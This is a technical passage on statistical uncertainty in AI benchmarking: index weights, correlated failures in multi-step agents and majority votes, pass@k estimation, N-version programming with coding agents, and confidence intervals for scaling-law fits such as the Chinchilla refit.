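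Since there is no probability distribution for the right weights, a range is the natural way to describe them. Mistral Large 4, for example, has category scores of 40.6, 18.9, 13.0 and 31.7. If a reader would accept any weight from 15% to 35% for each category, with the weights adding up to 100%, the index lies between 22.0 (most weight on coding and science) and 30.1 (most weight on the other two). Interval arithmetic that ignored the fixed total would give 15.6 to 36.5, which is another case of the dependency problem.

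Adding the sampling error at each end widens the range to 18.9–32.7. The weights contribute more to this width than the choice of questions, which contributes ±2.7.

A model that is ahead on every benchmark ranks higher under any weights, but if each model leads on some benchmarks, the order depends on the weights. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra has an ECI of 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 has 164. In a version of the index that uses only software engineering benchmarks, Fable leads by 167 to 164.

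Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains how the intervals for domain-specific versions of the index account for the choice of benchmarks. For each draw from the main fit, Epoch AI resamples the model's benchmark results ten times and recalculates its capability. A model can be scored with results on only two benchmarks in the domain, and half of its resamples then contain the same benchmark twice. In that case, the interval can give only a rough idea of how much other benchmarks would change the result.

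Longjohn and colleagues use a triangular chart to show how the choice of weights changes which model leads. Each corner stands for one category of VTAB tasks, and each point inside is a set of weights. They color each point by the leading model and leave it gray where the top two are too close to separate. The model Rotation comes sixth in the plain average, with 60.4%, but leads when structured-image tasks get most of the weight. Averaging each model's rank on every task, instead of its accuracy, puts Rotation third among the same six models.

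Putting benchmarks on a common scale also changes the weights. A common method, normalization, replaces each score by (score − low)/(high − low), where low and high are the ends of the scale for that benchmark. In the average, this divides each benchmark's weight by (high − low), so a raw point counts for more where the scale is narrow. When Longjohn and colleagues normalized the VTAB scores, the top two models changed places:

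| | Sup-Rotation-100% | Sup-Exemplar-100% | Difference, adjusted 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 68.0 | 67.6 | −0.1 to 0.8 |
| Average normalized accuracy | 88.4 | 89.5 | −2.1 to 0.0 |

Neither difference is statistically significant after a Bonferroni correction for three comparisons. But on a leaderboard that showed only the averages, the winner would depend on the scale.

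The Intelligence Index contains similar choices. A lead of 100 Elo points on AA-Briefcase is worth 0.75 index points, and it would be worth 1.5 if Artificial Analysis divided by 1,000 instead of 2,000. In version 5.0, the company removed 30 of the 70 problems in CritPt, all 30 of which seven leading models had solved on every attempt, and kept the benchmark's weight at 10%. Among models that always solve those 30, the change makes every gap on CritPt 1.75 times as large. The error grows by the same factor, so CritPt separates these models no better than before, but it has more influence on the index.

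Revisions of the index show how much such decisions can matter. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026), from September 3, puts GPT-6 Astra at 61, five points below Claude Fable 5.1. The next day, Artificial Analysis (2026) added AA-Briefcase and GDP.pdf and removed a science test that had become too easy. Version 4.3 added two more tests later that month, and the two models tied at 53 in the company's announcement. Tests that were not in the index on September 3 made up 40% of the new version. The company also changed the program that runs Terminal-Bench, which may explain part of the shift. The original five-point lead was larger than the ±3.4 uncertainty from the choice of questions in the current version.

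## Combining pass rates when failures are correlated

Averages and differences are weighted sums, so their error depends only on the errors of the scores and the correlations between those errors. Products require more information. They are used to estimate how often an agent will complete ten steps in a row from how often it completes one, or how often three models will all fail at once from how often each fails. People usually multiply the rates, but two kinds of dependence can make the result wrong.

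The errors in the estimated pass rates may depend on each other. For example, a lenient grader that inflates the measured rate for one step probably inflates the others too. The failures themselves may also depend on each other, because an agent that has misunderstood a task at step 3 is more likely to fail at step 4. Interval arithmetic protects only against dependence between the estimation errors. If failures are correlated, multiplying the rates is the wrong formula, and interval arithmetic can't correct it.

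### Ten steps in a row

Suppose an agent succeeds at each of ten steps with probability 0.95 ± 0.02. If the failures are independent, it completes the task with probability 0.95¹⁰, or 0.60. Interval arithmetic gives a range of 0.93¹⁰ to 0.97¹⁰, or 0.48 to 0.74. That range already covers the case where all ten estimates are too high or too low together. If evaluators had measured each step separately, with independent errors, the root-sum-of-squares rule would give about 0.60 ± 0.04.

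To see what dependent failures can do, take each step's success rate as exactly 0.95. Each step then fails in 5% of runs. If no run ever contains two failures, the failures spoil 10 × 5% = 50% of the runs, and the agent completes the task half the time. If all ten steps always fail in the same runs, they spoil only 5% of them, and the agent completes the task 95% of the time. These extremes are the Fréchet bounds, which Maurice Fréchet derived in the 1930s:

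max(0, p₁ + … + pₖ − (k − 1)) ≤ P(all k succeed) ≤ min(p₁, …, pₖ).

The lower bound is the Bonferroni inequality applied to steps instead of confidence intervals. Both bounds rise with every pᵢ, so evaluating the lower bound at 0.93 and the upper bound at 0.97 is enough to account for the error bars. This table shows the results, with ranges rounded outward.

| Failures at different steps | Each rate exactly 0.95 | Each rate 0.95 ± 0.02 |
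|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.60 | 0.48 to 0.74 |
| Positively dependent | 0.59 to 0.95 | 0.48 to 0.97 |
| Dependent in an unknown way | 0.50 to 0.95 | 0.30 to 0.97 |

Here, "positively dependent" means that all ten steps succeed together at least as often as they would if they were independent. This is plausible when some tasks are harder than others at every step. It would be false if, for example, the agent had a fixed amount of time, and failing one step by rushing it left more time to get the next one right.

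An evaluator can also avoid having to know how failures are correlated by measuring each step's pass rate only in runs that completed all the earlier steps. The product of these conditional rates is exactly the success rate of the whole task, however the failures are correlated, so interval arithmetic gives a valid range. But if the evaluator has such runs, it is simpler to count how many completed the whole task.

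### Backups and votes

When models serve as backups for each other, however, correlated failures make the system fail more often than the product of the individual failure rates. Suppose three models each fail on 10% of questions. If their failures are independent, all three fail on 0.1³ = 0.1% of questions. A majority vote fails when at least two models fail, which happens on 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8% of questions.

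Each model fails on 10% of questions, so all three can fail together on at most 10%. Their failure rates add up to 30%, and the vote fails only when at least two models fail, so it can fail on at most 15% of questions.

| How the failures overlap | All three fail | Majority vote fails |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 0.1% | 2.8% |
| All three always fail together | 10% | 10% |
| Exactly two always fail together | 0% | 15% |
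| Unknown | 0 to 10% | 0 to 15% |

In the third row, each pair of models fails together on a separate 5% of the questions, and the vote does worse than a single model.

Adding error bars to the failure rates does not account for these possibilities. If each model fails on 10 ± 3% of questions, interval arithmetic on the product f³ gives a range of 0.03% to 0.22% for the rate at which all three fail. Without assuming independence, the upper bound is 13%, about 60 times the top of that range.

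### Several attempts at the same task

Evaluators often let a model try each task several times and report one of two rates. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, which suits tasks where a checker can pick out the right answer. Pass^k is the probability that all k attempts succeed, which suits a service that has to work every time.

The average success rate across tasks is not enough to calculate pass@k or pass^k. If a model always solves one of a benchmark's two tasks and never solves the other, its average success rate is 0.5. Treating two attempts at a task as independent, each with that success rate, gives a pass@2 of 1 − 0.5² = 0.75 and a pass^2 of 0.5² = 0.25. The true value of both is 0.50, because a second attempt at either task always has the same result as the first.

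The attempts at either task are independent of each other. But across the benchmark, a failed attempt reveals that the task is the impossible one, so the next attempt will fail too. Let θ be the model's success rate on a task and p the average of θ over tasks. Then

- pass^2 = p² + Var(θ);
- pass@2 = 1 − (1 − p)² − Var(θ).

Var(θ) is the same quantity as Var(x) in Miller's formula for the error of a score. It is zero only when every task is equally hard, which is the only case where we can raise the average rate to a power.

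The remedy is to calculate the rate for each task and average afterwards. If a model succeeds in c of n attempts at a task, the estimates for that task are

- pass@k: 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k);
- pass^k: C(c, k)/C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. With three successes in five attempts, there are ten possible pairs of attempts. One pair contains two failures and three contain two successes, so pass@2 is 0.9 and pass^2 is 0.3. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) shows that the pass@k formula is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average however few attempts there are, as long as n is at least k. The result for the benchmark is then an average over tasks, with the usual standard error of an average.

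Putting the task's observed rate of 0.6 into the power formulas would give 0.84 and 0.36 instead. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* warns that this shortcut consistently underestimates pass@k. Using the benchmark's average rate overestimates it. Two reports that use different shortcuts can therefore disagree about pass@k even with the same raw data.

### Extrapolating to more attempts than the test had

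The unbiased formulas can't estimate pass^60 from five attempts per task. A beta-binomial model can, at the price of an assumption about how success rates vary between tasks. It assumes that each task's θ comes from a Beta(α, β) distribution and that the attempts at a task are independent once θ is fixed. An evaluator chooses the α and β that make the observed counts of successes most likely, and then calculates

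- pass^k = [α/(α + β)] × [(α + 1)/(α + β + 1)] × … × [(α + k − 1)/(α + β + k − 1)];
- pass@k = 1 minus the same product with β in place of α in the numerators.

Setting α = 0.95 and β = 0.05 gives an average success rate of 0.95 and the variation in difficulty that Wang's model of benchmark questions implies. Pass^10 is then 0.86, compared with 0.60 if all tasks are equally hard. The same calculation applies to the ten-step task if its steps share their difficulty in this way. At 100 attempts, the figures are 0.77 and 0.006. The difference arises because the tested model almost never fails at most tasks in this example, so more attempts at them barely lower Pass^k.

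Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026), in *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, tested a slightly more general version, which can mix up to four Beta distributions. They used results from 104 model-benchmark pairs, with 80 attempts per task. They fitted the mixture to a few attempts per task and compared its predictions with the unbiased estimates from all 80. The next table gives the average error, in percentage points, when they predicted 60 attempts from five. The shortcut raises each task's observed rate to a power.

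| Tasks per benchmark | Pass^60, shortcut | Pass^60, Beta mixture | Pass@60, shortcut | Pass@60, Beta mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 (competition mathematics, 20 models) | 17.0 | 5.8 | 12.3 | 4.6 |
| 30 to 53 (competition mathematics, newer set) | 23.4 | 9.9 | 8.8 | 3.8 |
| 3,600 (graduate-level questions) | 14.5 | 1.8 | 17.9 | 1.6 |

A single Beta distribution was enough in 95% of the fits, so the ordinary beta-binomial model would usually have done as well. When the test had at least k attempts per task, the unbiased formulas beat the mixture on every dataset, and Tironi and colleagues recommend them in that case.

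An error of six or ten points is still large for a reliability figure, and such long extrapolations need care. Five attempts per task give direct estimates only of the averages of θ through θ⁵. Pass^60 is the average of θ⁶⁰, so its estimate also depends on the assumed shape of the distribution. A task with a true success rate of 99% passes all five attempts 95% of the time and so looks perfect, but it passes 60 in a row only 55% of the time.

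Tironi and colleagues also calculate 95% intervals. For 20 models on the mathematics competition AIME 2025, with five attempts at each of 30 tasks, all 60 intervals contained the 80-attempt value. The intervals allow for a different choice of tasks, which makes them 25 to 30 points wide on average, but the 80-attempt values come from the same 30 tasks. Intervals for generalized accuracy should nearly always contain a benchmark-accuracy value, so the check doesn't measure how often they would contain the correct value for new tasks.

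### How often failures coincide in practice

Software engineers dealt with correlated failures long before language models. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, all the versions run, and the majority output wins. The expected gain in reliability depends on the versions failing independently. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) had 27 students at two universities each write a missile-defense program from the same specification. Each program had to pass 200 random tests and then ran on a million more. A program failed a test if any of its 241 outputs differed from those of a reference program.

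Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. Based on the published test statistic, two or more programs would have failed together on about 126 tests if failures had been independent. Two or more actually failed together on 1,255 tests, including two tests on which eight programs failed.

Some pairs of programs failed together much more often than the total suggests. If two programs fail Fᵢ and Fⱼ of T tests independently, they should share about FᵢFⱼ/T failures. One program from Virginia failed 323 tests and one from California failed 936, so they should have shared about 0.3 failures. They shared all 323, the most that the Fréchet bound allows, although the programmers had never worked together.

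Many of the shared faults came from similar misunderstandings of geometry. For instance, more than one student tested whether three points lie on a line by checking for an angle of zero and forgot that 180 degrees also counts. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder than others for everyone. If so, the formula for two attempts applies here too. When the chance of failure varies between inputs, two programs with average failure rate f both fail with probability f² plus the variance of that chance, even if their failures are otherwise independent.

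Supporters of N-version programming disputed the study. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some critics had made inaccurate statements about it. Their original conclusion applied to only one program and did not mean that the method never works. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) later analyzed the shared faults and concluded that minor changes in how the teams worked would do little to prevent them.

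*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students. It kept the specification, the 200 entry tests and the million trials, and 48 programs in three languages qualified. Two or more programs failed together on 429 tests, while 115 would be expected if failures were independent. Of the 146 pairs of programs in different languages where both failed at least once, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs. The most common mistake was again geometric. Many agents computed the circle through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them.

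Voting still helped, reducing the average number of failures in the million tests from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. But one very bad program caused more than half of the single-program failures, and the other 47 averaged only 173. Voting is good at removing an outlier like that, but it did much less about the shared mistake. About 32% of the possible groups of three failed at least one test. Those groups averaged 416 failures, very close to the maximum of 419, as we would expect if nearly all of them contained at least two programs with the same fault.

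Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, covered more ground, with 12 models, 224 programming-contest problems, five languages and three kinds of prompt. They chose problems that were neither too easy nor too hard for models and dropped programs that failed three basic tests. For votes of three and five programs, they then compared the gain in reliability with the gain that independent failures would have brought:

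- Votes among programs in general achieved 43% of that gain with three programs and 44% with five.
- Votes among programs by the same model achieved 27% and 24%.

With five programs, reliability rose from 0.88 to 0.91, whereas it would have risen to about 0.95 if failures were independent. Changing the model reduced the overlap in failures somewhat, changing the language reduced it less, and changing the prompt had almost no effect.

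Shared failures are also common when models answer questions instead of writing code. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one leaderboard, where random choice would give 33%, and 42% on another, where it would give 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often. These figures don't measure how often both models fail, but they matter for votes, because two models that give the same wrong answer win a vote that different wrong answers might have split.

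The study also simulates a job market in which 20 firms each rank the same applicants with a randomly chosen model and interview the top quarter. If the rankings were independent, 0.75²⁰ or 0.3% of applicants would get no interview, but in the simulation about 20% got none. Some of the agreement between rankings may be justified, since accurate rankings for the same job should place the same unsuitable people near the bottom. Multiplying the rejection rates still underestimates the share of applicants with no interview by a factor of about 60.

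*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports even closer agreement among 15 models. When they answered a question wrongly, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Their majority vote was right on 84.3% of questions, less than the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4%. The paper attributes this to correlated errors, but weak members can also lower a vote's accuracy. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, formed all 455 groups of three from 15 models of mixed quality and found that the majority vote was less accurate on average than the group's best member, by 2 points on easier questions and 10 on harder ones. Among models of similar accuracy, which give a fairer test of diversity, groups of three different models beat three answers from the best single model by 2.7 points on average.

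Chen also measured how often all 67 models in the pool failed on the same problem. This happened on 17 of 330 problems from the mathematics benchmark MATH-500, or 5.2%, with a 95% interval from 3.0% to 8.1%. If failures were independent, the rate would be practically zero. The rate cannot exceed the best model's failure rate of 16.4%, which is the Fréchet upper bound, and it was about a third of that. Some of the 17 may have a wrong answer in the key, which would make every model appear to fail. Whatever the cause, no vote or other rule that picks one of the models' answers could have scored above 94.8%.

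### When a measured correlation can replace the worst case

For two systems, a measured correlation is enough. If they fail at rates f₁ and f₂ and r is the correlation between their failures, then

P(both fail) = f₁f₂ + r × √(f₁(1 − f₁)f₂(1 − f₂)).

If two models each fail on 10% of questions and their failures have a correlation r between 0.2 and 0.5, both fail on 2.8% to 5.5% of questions. This range is much narrower than the Fréchet range of 0 to 10%, and it excludes both the 1% expected if failures were independent and the worst case of 10%.

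Chen proves that for three or more systems, even the correlations between all the pairs don't determine how often every system fails at once. Suppose three models each fail on 10% of questions and each pair fails together on 3%, so that every pairwise correlation is about 0.22. If the third model fails whenever the other two do, all three fail together on 3% of questions, and their majority vote also fails on 3%. If all three never fail together, the vote fails on 9%, because each of the three pairs fails on a different 3% of questions. The pairwise measurements still narrow the range for the vote's failure rate from 0–15% to 3–9%.

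A statistical model fitted to the correlations can fill this gap only by assumption. Chen fitted a standard one, the Gaussian copula, to the correlations between all pairs of the 67 models. It predicted that all 67 would fail on 2.3% of the MATH-500 problems, less than half the observed rate. There was no shortfall for a single pair, but it grew with the number of models in the pool.

Counting the event of interest directly and putting an exact interval around the count is safer. If three models never all fail the same question in a set of 300, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the rate of joint failure is 1.0%, a tenth of the Fréchet bound. If an agent completes 60 of 100 full runs of the ten-step task, the Wilson interval for its completion rate is 0.50 to 0.69, whereas knowing each step's pass rate exactly would only narrow the completion rate to between 0.50 and 0.95.

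Direct counting requires many questions when failures are rare. To show that three models all fail together on at most 0.1% of questions, the rate that independence predicts, an evaluator needs about 3,000 questions without a joint failure. Showing a rate of at most one in a million would take about three million. For this reason, Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming independence for software that must almost never fail, and that the other arguments for independence are too weak to justify it either. At such low failure rates, the evidence supports only the worst-case bound.

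A measured joint failure rate also holds only for the kind of question used to measure it. Chen gave the models the same 79 science questions in two formats. With multiple choice, at least one model was right on each question, perhaps because some model in a large pool will guess correctly. When the models had to write their own answers, all of them failed on 10 of the 79. In the programming study by Nogueira and colleagues, 66% of program pairs shared significantly more failures than expected by chance on ordinary inputs, and 72% did on extreme ones, such as those of the maximum size. A joint failure rate measured on routine questions will therefore probably be too low for difficult ones.

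New versions of the models can change the rate too. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on using AI models to write, defend and test software, calls for remeasuring the correlation after every update. It also warns that a trick that gets past one learned checker often works on others. If an attacker can choose the inputs, the share of ordinary questions on which all the checkers fail is a poor measure of the risk, because the attacker needs only one input that defeats them all and can look for it among cases that random testing almost never reaches.

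## Carrying uncertainty through a scaling-law fit

A scaling law predicts how well a model will perform from the resources used to train it. Researchers train many small models, fit a curve to the results and extend the curve to a model that may need hundreds of times as much computation. The errors in the curve's estimated constants are often so strongly correlated that combining them as separate intervals makes an accurate curve look almost useless.

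Most scaling laws predict the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. The most widely used formula comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), and D is the number of tokens (short pieces of text) in the training data. E is the loss that would remain no matter how large N and D became. The other two terms shrink as N and D grow, at rates set by α and β.

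Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models and looked for the five constants that best matched the logarithms of the losses. They measured the mismatch with the Huber loss, which squares small errors but counts large ones only in proportion to their size, so a few odd runs have limited influence. They ran an optimizer from many starting points and kept the best fit.

If E is known and D is very large, the formula is a straight line on logarithmic axes: log(L − E) = log A − α log N. The intercept, log A, corresponds to a model with one parameter, far smaller than any model people train. A slight change in slope barely moves the line near the data but moves the intercept a long way, so an error in α comes with a matching error in A.

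### A straight line far from its intercept

Suppose a laboratory trains seven models with 10¹⁷, 10¹⁸ and so on up to 10²³ FLOP (arithmetic operations). Let x be the base-10 logarithm of this compute and y the base-10 logarithm of the excess loss L − E. If each y has an independent standard error of 0.026, the fitted line has a standard error of 0.01 at x = 20, the center of the data, and its slope has a standard error of 0.005.

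If the line is written as y = a + bx, its intercept is 20 units from the center, so the standard error of a is √(0.01² + (20 × 0.005)²), or 0.1005. Treating a and b as separate intervals gives an error at x = 20 of 0.1005 + 20 × 0.005, or ±0.20, whereas the true error there is ±0.01. For the excess loss itself, the interval calculation gives an uncertainty of a factor of 1.6, although the laboratory knows the value to about 2%.

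The extra width comes from pairs of values that the data rule out, such as a high intercept with a high slope, which would put the line far above all seven points. The errors of a and b have a correlation of −0.995. The dependency problem is not the cause, because a and b each appear only once.

Measuring x from the center avoids most of the trouble. In y = c + b(x − 20), c is the height of the line at the center, and its error is uncorrelated with the error in the slope b. At x = 25, interval arithmetic then gives an error of ±(0.01 + 5 × 0.005) = ±0.035, and the root-sum-of-squares rule gives the correct ±0.027.

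| Method | Error at x = 20 | Error at x = 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Separate intervals for intercept and slope | ±0.20 | ±0.23 |
| Root-sum-of-squares, ignoring the correlation | ±0.14 | ±0.16 |
| Separate intervals after centering | ±0.01 | ±0.035 |
| Correct standard error | ±0.01 | ±0.027 |

The forecast does not depend equally on all seven models. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, use a standard result for straight-line fits: if the measurement at xⱼ is off by ε, the prediction at x* is off by hⱼε, where

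hⱼ = 1/K + (x* − x̄)(xⱼ − x̄)/Σ(xₖ − x̄)²

and K is the number of measurements. For the forecast at x = 25, h is 0.68 for the largest model, 0.14 for the middle one and −0.39 for the smallest. If poor tuning makes the smallest model's excess loss 10% too high, the forecast will be about 4% too low. This is a realistic danger, because Lourie and colleagues found small models especially sensitive to training settings such as the learning rate. When they tried only 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each model size, they could not fit a reliable law, but with 256 they obtained an accurate one.

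### The covariance matrix and the bootstrap

Centering is unnecessary if the covariance of the constants is available. The line is a weighted sum of a and b, so the usual formula gives

Var(y) = Var(a) + x²Var(b) + 2x Cov(a, b).

At x = 25 this is 0.0101 + 0.015625 − 0.025 = 0.000725, and its square root is 0.027. The terms nearly cancel, so they must be calculated with enough digits. Rounding the correlation from −0.995 to −1.00 would give an error of 0.0005 at x = 20, which is 20 times too small.

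The covariance matrix of the fitted constants can still carry the uncertainty when the full formula is not a weighted sum of those constants. *Are Scaling Laws of Universal MLIPs Universal?* (2026), a paper on models that predict the forces between atoms, draws 1,000 complete sets of constants from a joint normal distribution with the fitted covariance matrix, which preserves the correlations between constants. To get an interval for a forecast, an analyst calculates the forecast from each set and takes the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles. The positive constants are drawn as logarithms, so they can't become negative.

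The bootstrap does not assume a normal distribution. The analyst resamples the training runs with replacement, refits all the constants, calculates a forecast, and repeats this at least a thousand times. Each forecast must use constants from a single refit. If one training run supplies several losses, the analyst should resample whole runs, for the same reason as with grouped questions. *Fault-tolerant foundation models* (2026) used 1,500 refits to look for correlations and found only weak ones between some constants of its formula, so the strength of the correlations has to be measured for each law.

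Some papers resample without replacement, which gives intervals that are too narrow. *Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts* (2026) uses 100 refits, each on a random 90% of the observations. Because these refits share most of their data, their spread is only √(1/0.9 − 1), or a third, of the standard error for a well-behaved fit. With 80% subsets, it is half. The paper's intervals should therefore be about three times as wide, though it treats their narrowness as a sign of stable estimates.

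A Bayesian fit is another option. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) argues that a single best estimate is too risky to rely on when deciding whether to spend more compute. Its network instead produces a distribution of forecasts that depends on the prior.

Readers can best calculate these errors if a paper publishes its fitting code and a table with the N, D, loss and random seed of every run, including the runs left out of the fit. If the data are secret, the paper can publish the bootstrap draws, with one row per refit. The minimum is the constants and their covariance matrix, which has 15 distinct entries for five constants. A separate interval for each constant is not enough. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of scaling-law research, found analysis code for only 19 of 42 papers.

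### The Chinchilla intervals

Hoffmann and colleagues asked how to divide a compute budget C between a larger model and more data. Training takes about 6ND operations. Minimizing the formula under that constraint gives a best model size proportional to C^a, with a = β/(α + β). They estimated a in three ways. Two methods that did not use the formula gave 0.50 and 0.49, and the formula gave 0.46, with an 80% interval from 0.454 to 0.455. They concluded that parameters and data should grow at about equal rates, so they trained Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 tokens per parameter.

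Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) of Epoch AI tried to reproduce the third method in *Chinchilla Scaling*. They did not have the original data, so they recovered 245 runs from the positions and colors of points in a published chart and left out five outliers. They then refitted the formula to 4,000 bootstrap samples.

| | Hoffmann and colleagues | Refit (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.693 | 1.817 (0.03) |
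| A | 406 | 482 (125) |
| α | 0.339 | 0.348 (0.02) |
| B | 411 | 2,085 (1,293) |
| β | 0.285 | 0.366 (0.02) |
| a | 0.454 | 0.513 (0.018) |
| Best tokens per parameter | about 70 | about 20 |

The refit's 80% interval for a is about 0.05 wide, roughly 50 times the original width. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that an interval as narrow as the original would take over 600,000 training runs. The original team later confirmed that their program had averaged the Huber loss over the runs instead of summing it, which made the loss values so small that the optimizer stopped too early. The optimizer also stopped early in every bootstrap refit, so the constants barely moved from their starting values and seemed very precise.

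After the refit, the third method agreed with the other two and with the ratio of tokens to parameters used for Chinchilla. For larger models, trained with 10²⁶ FLOP or more, the data are consistent with any ratio from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter.

The separate standard errors in the table can't reproduce that range. Moving each constant by one standard error in the least favorable direction gives a range from 0.03 to 2,700 tokens per parameter at 10²⁶ FLOP. Nearly all of this wider range comes from combinations of constants that would not fit the data. When Besiroglu and colleagues put the five outliers back, B rose to 12,530 with a standard error of 61,650, but the best ratio of tokens to parameters rose only to 25.6. The data determine this ratio much better than they determine B by itself.

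The covariance matrix also made it easier to detect the faulty fit. When the constants are compared one at a time, the original values of A, B and α are consistent with the refit. The strongest disagreement is over E, with a p-value of about 3 in a million. A joint test of all five constants, which uses their correlations, gives a p-value below 10⁻⁴⁸.

Rounding the fitted exponents also introduced error. The original paper printed α and β as 0.34 and 0.28, while comments in its source file gave 0.3392 and 0.2849. At Chinchilla's intended budget of 5.76 × 10²³ FLOP, the more precise values imply about 59 tokens per parameter and the rounded ones about 93.

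Despite these errors, *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) concludes that the practical advice holds up well under changes to the data and method. But some published intervals are still suspiciously narrow. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025), which used 4,096 bootstrap refits, reports a as 0.513 with a 90% interval from 0.513 to 0.513, based on 73 ordinary training runs. That is more than 50 times narrower than the interval the 240 Chinchilla runs can support. Very clean data or refits that stop near their starting values might explain the difference. Starting some refits from very different values would help distinguish between these explanations.

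### Different curves that fit almost equally well

An optimizer can run to the end and still return only one of many good fits, which leaves the uncertainty hidden. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) fitted the Chinchilla formula in the usual way to four published sets of training runs. They then searched for other constants that matched the data at least as well, and compared forecasts at 300 times the largest training compute. Between the most extreme fits, estimates of the compute needed to reach the same loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146.

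Part of this disagreement came from poor optimization, because the usual fits had errors 2% to 180% above the smallest possible. Better optimization may not be enough to resolve it, since in a synthetic example, two fits within 1% of the smallest possible error still differed 75-fold in the compute they predicted.

Mlodozeniec and Frei use interval analysis to find the whole range of forecasts that near-optimal fits can give. They rewrite the formula so that its constants refer to the smallest training run, which makes every prediction within the data rise with each constant. For any box of possible constants, two opposite corners give the lowest and highest prediction for each run. If the observed loss lies outside that range, every fit in the box must miss it by at least the gap. If these unavoidable errors add up to more than a near-optimal fit could have, the program discards the box.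 Otherwise it splits the box and tests the pieces. The surviving boxes contain every near-optimal fit, so their forecasts give a guaranteed range.

Interval arithmetic works well here because it starts from the data instead of from separate errors for the fitted constants. But it is slow. For a formula with three constants, computing each end of the range took under a minute, but tight ranges for five constants needed more computing than was available. The factors of 14 to 146 therefore come from an ordinary search, and the true ranges may be wider.

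The guarantee covers fits within a chosen tolerance of the best one, but that tolerance is not a confidence level. In a least-squares fit of five constants to 50 runs with independent normal errors, the joint 95% confidence region includes fits whose squared error is up to about 27% above the minimum. A tolerance of 1% is therefore much too strict to cover that region.

### The form of the curve

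Intervals for the constants assume that the formula still holds beyond the data. The straight-line example also assumed that the laboratory knew the floor, E. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) points out that estimating E adds uncertainty that is coupled to the other constants. This matters most in long extrapolations, where the floor makes up nearly all of the predicted value. Lourie and colleagues fitted the same law to independent samples of 128 runs at each of four small sizes. The fitted curves agreed near the data, but their floors varied widely.

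This can change which design looks better. Lourie and colleagues compared two positions for the normalization layers in a language model, which keep its internal values in a stable range. The design that did worse at the tested sizes appeared to eventually overtake the other when each had its own floor, but not when they shared one.

A good fit to the existing data is weak evidence for a formula. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the Chinchilla formula described the original runs well as a whole, but predicted held-out runs less well as the gap in compute grew. *Skaling* (2026) compared it with a formula that combines the effects of model size and data differently. In the most distant forecasts, the errors on one full grid of runs were similar, at 2.5 for the Chinchilla formula and 2.3 for the other, but on an L-shaped subset of the grid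 they were 9.8 and 1.6. Hoffmann and colleagues had noticed a bend at high compute, which suggested that their Chinchilla formula might overestimate the best model size.

The bootstrap does not reveal such errors, or errors from approximations in the method, because every refit uses the same formula and the same approximations. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows that fitting parabolas to the losses at each compute budget, one of the two methods that had given plausible answers, is biased even when the data contain no noise. For the published Llama 3 data, the paper estimates that this bias would waste about $1.4 million of compute (90% interval $0.4 million to $2.9 million).

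An analyst can compare several formulas and report the range of their forecasts. A more direct test is to hold out the largest runs, predict them from the smaller ones and record the errors. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) uses conformal prediction to set the width of an interval from these errors. The interval's stated coverage depends on the next forecast being like the test forecasts, so it may not hold if the new model is much further from the fitted data than the held-out runs were.

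### Variation between training runs

Training the same model again with a different random seed gives a different loss. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) measured a standard deviation of 0.008 across five runs of a 300-million-parameter model. *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) found a standard deviation of 0.003 for a 50-million-parameter model trained on more data, and one up to three times as large with higher learning rates or smaller batches. The loss is about 2, but little of it can still be removed, so even these small differences matter. Under the refitted Chinchilla formula, lowering the loss by 0.008 at Chinchilla's size would take about a third more compute.

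A confidence interval for the curve does not include this variation in the new run. In the straight-line example, the curve has a standard error of 0.027 at x = 25. If new runs scatter around the curve with a standard deviation of 0.026, as the seven measured models do, the standard error for predicting one new run's result is √(0.027² + 0.026²), or 0.037. More small runs would reduce only the curve's standard error.

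Authors often have just one run at each combination of model size and data. *M3* (2026), a paper on a model of financial markets, fits its law to 20 losses from such runs and warns that its bootstrap intervals leave out run-to-run variation. The warning is stricter than necessary if the runs are independent, because their random differences then appear as scatter around the curve, which the bootstrap can carry through. But the paper can't separate that scatter from faults in the formula, and the scatter doesn't show any error that all the runs share. *Data Density Scaling Laws for Image Self-Distillation* (2026) keeps its fitted laws fixed and resamples only the test results, so its intervals do omit variation from both seeds and fitting, as the paper states beside them.

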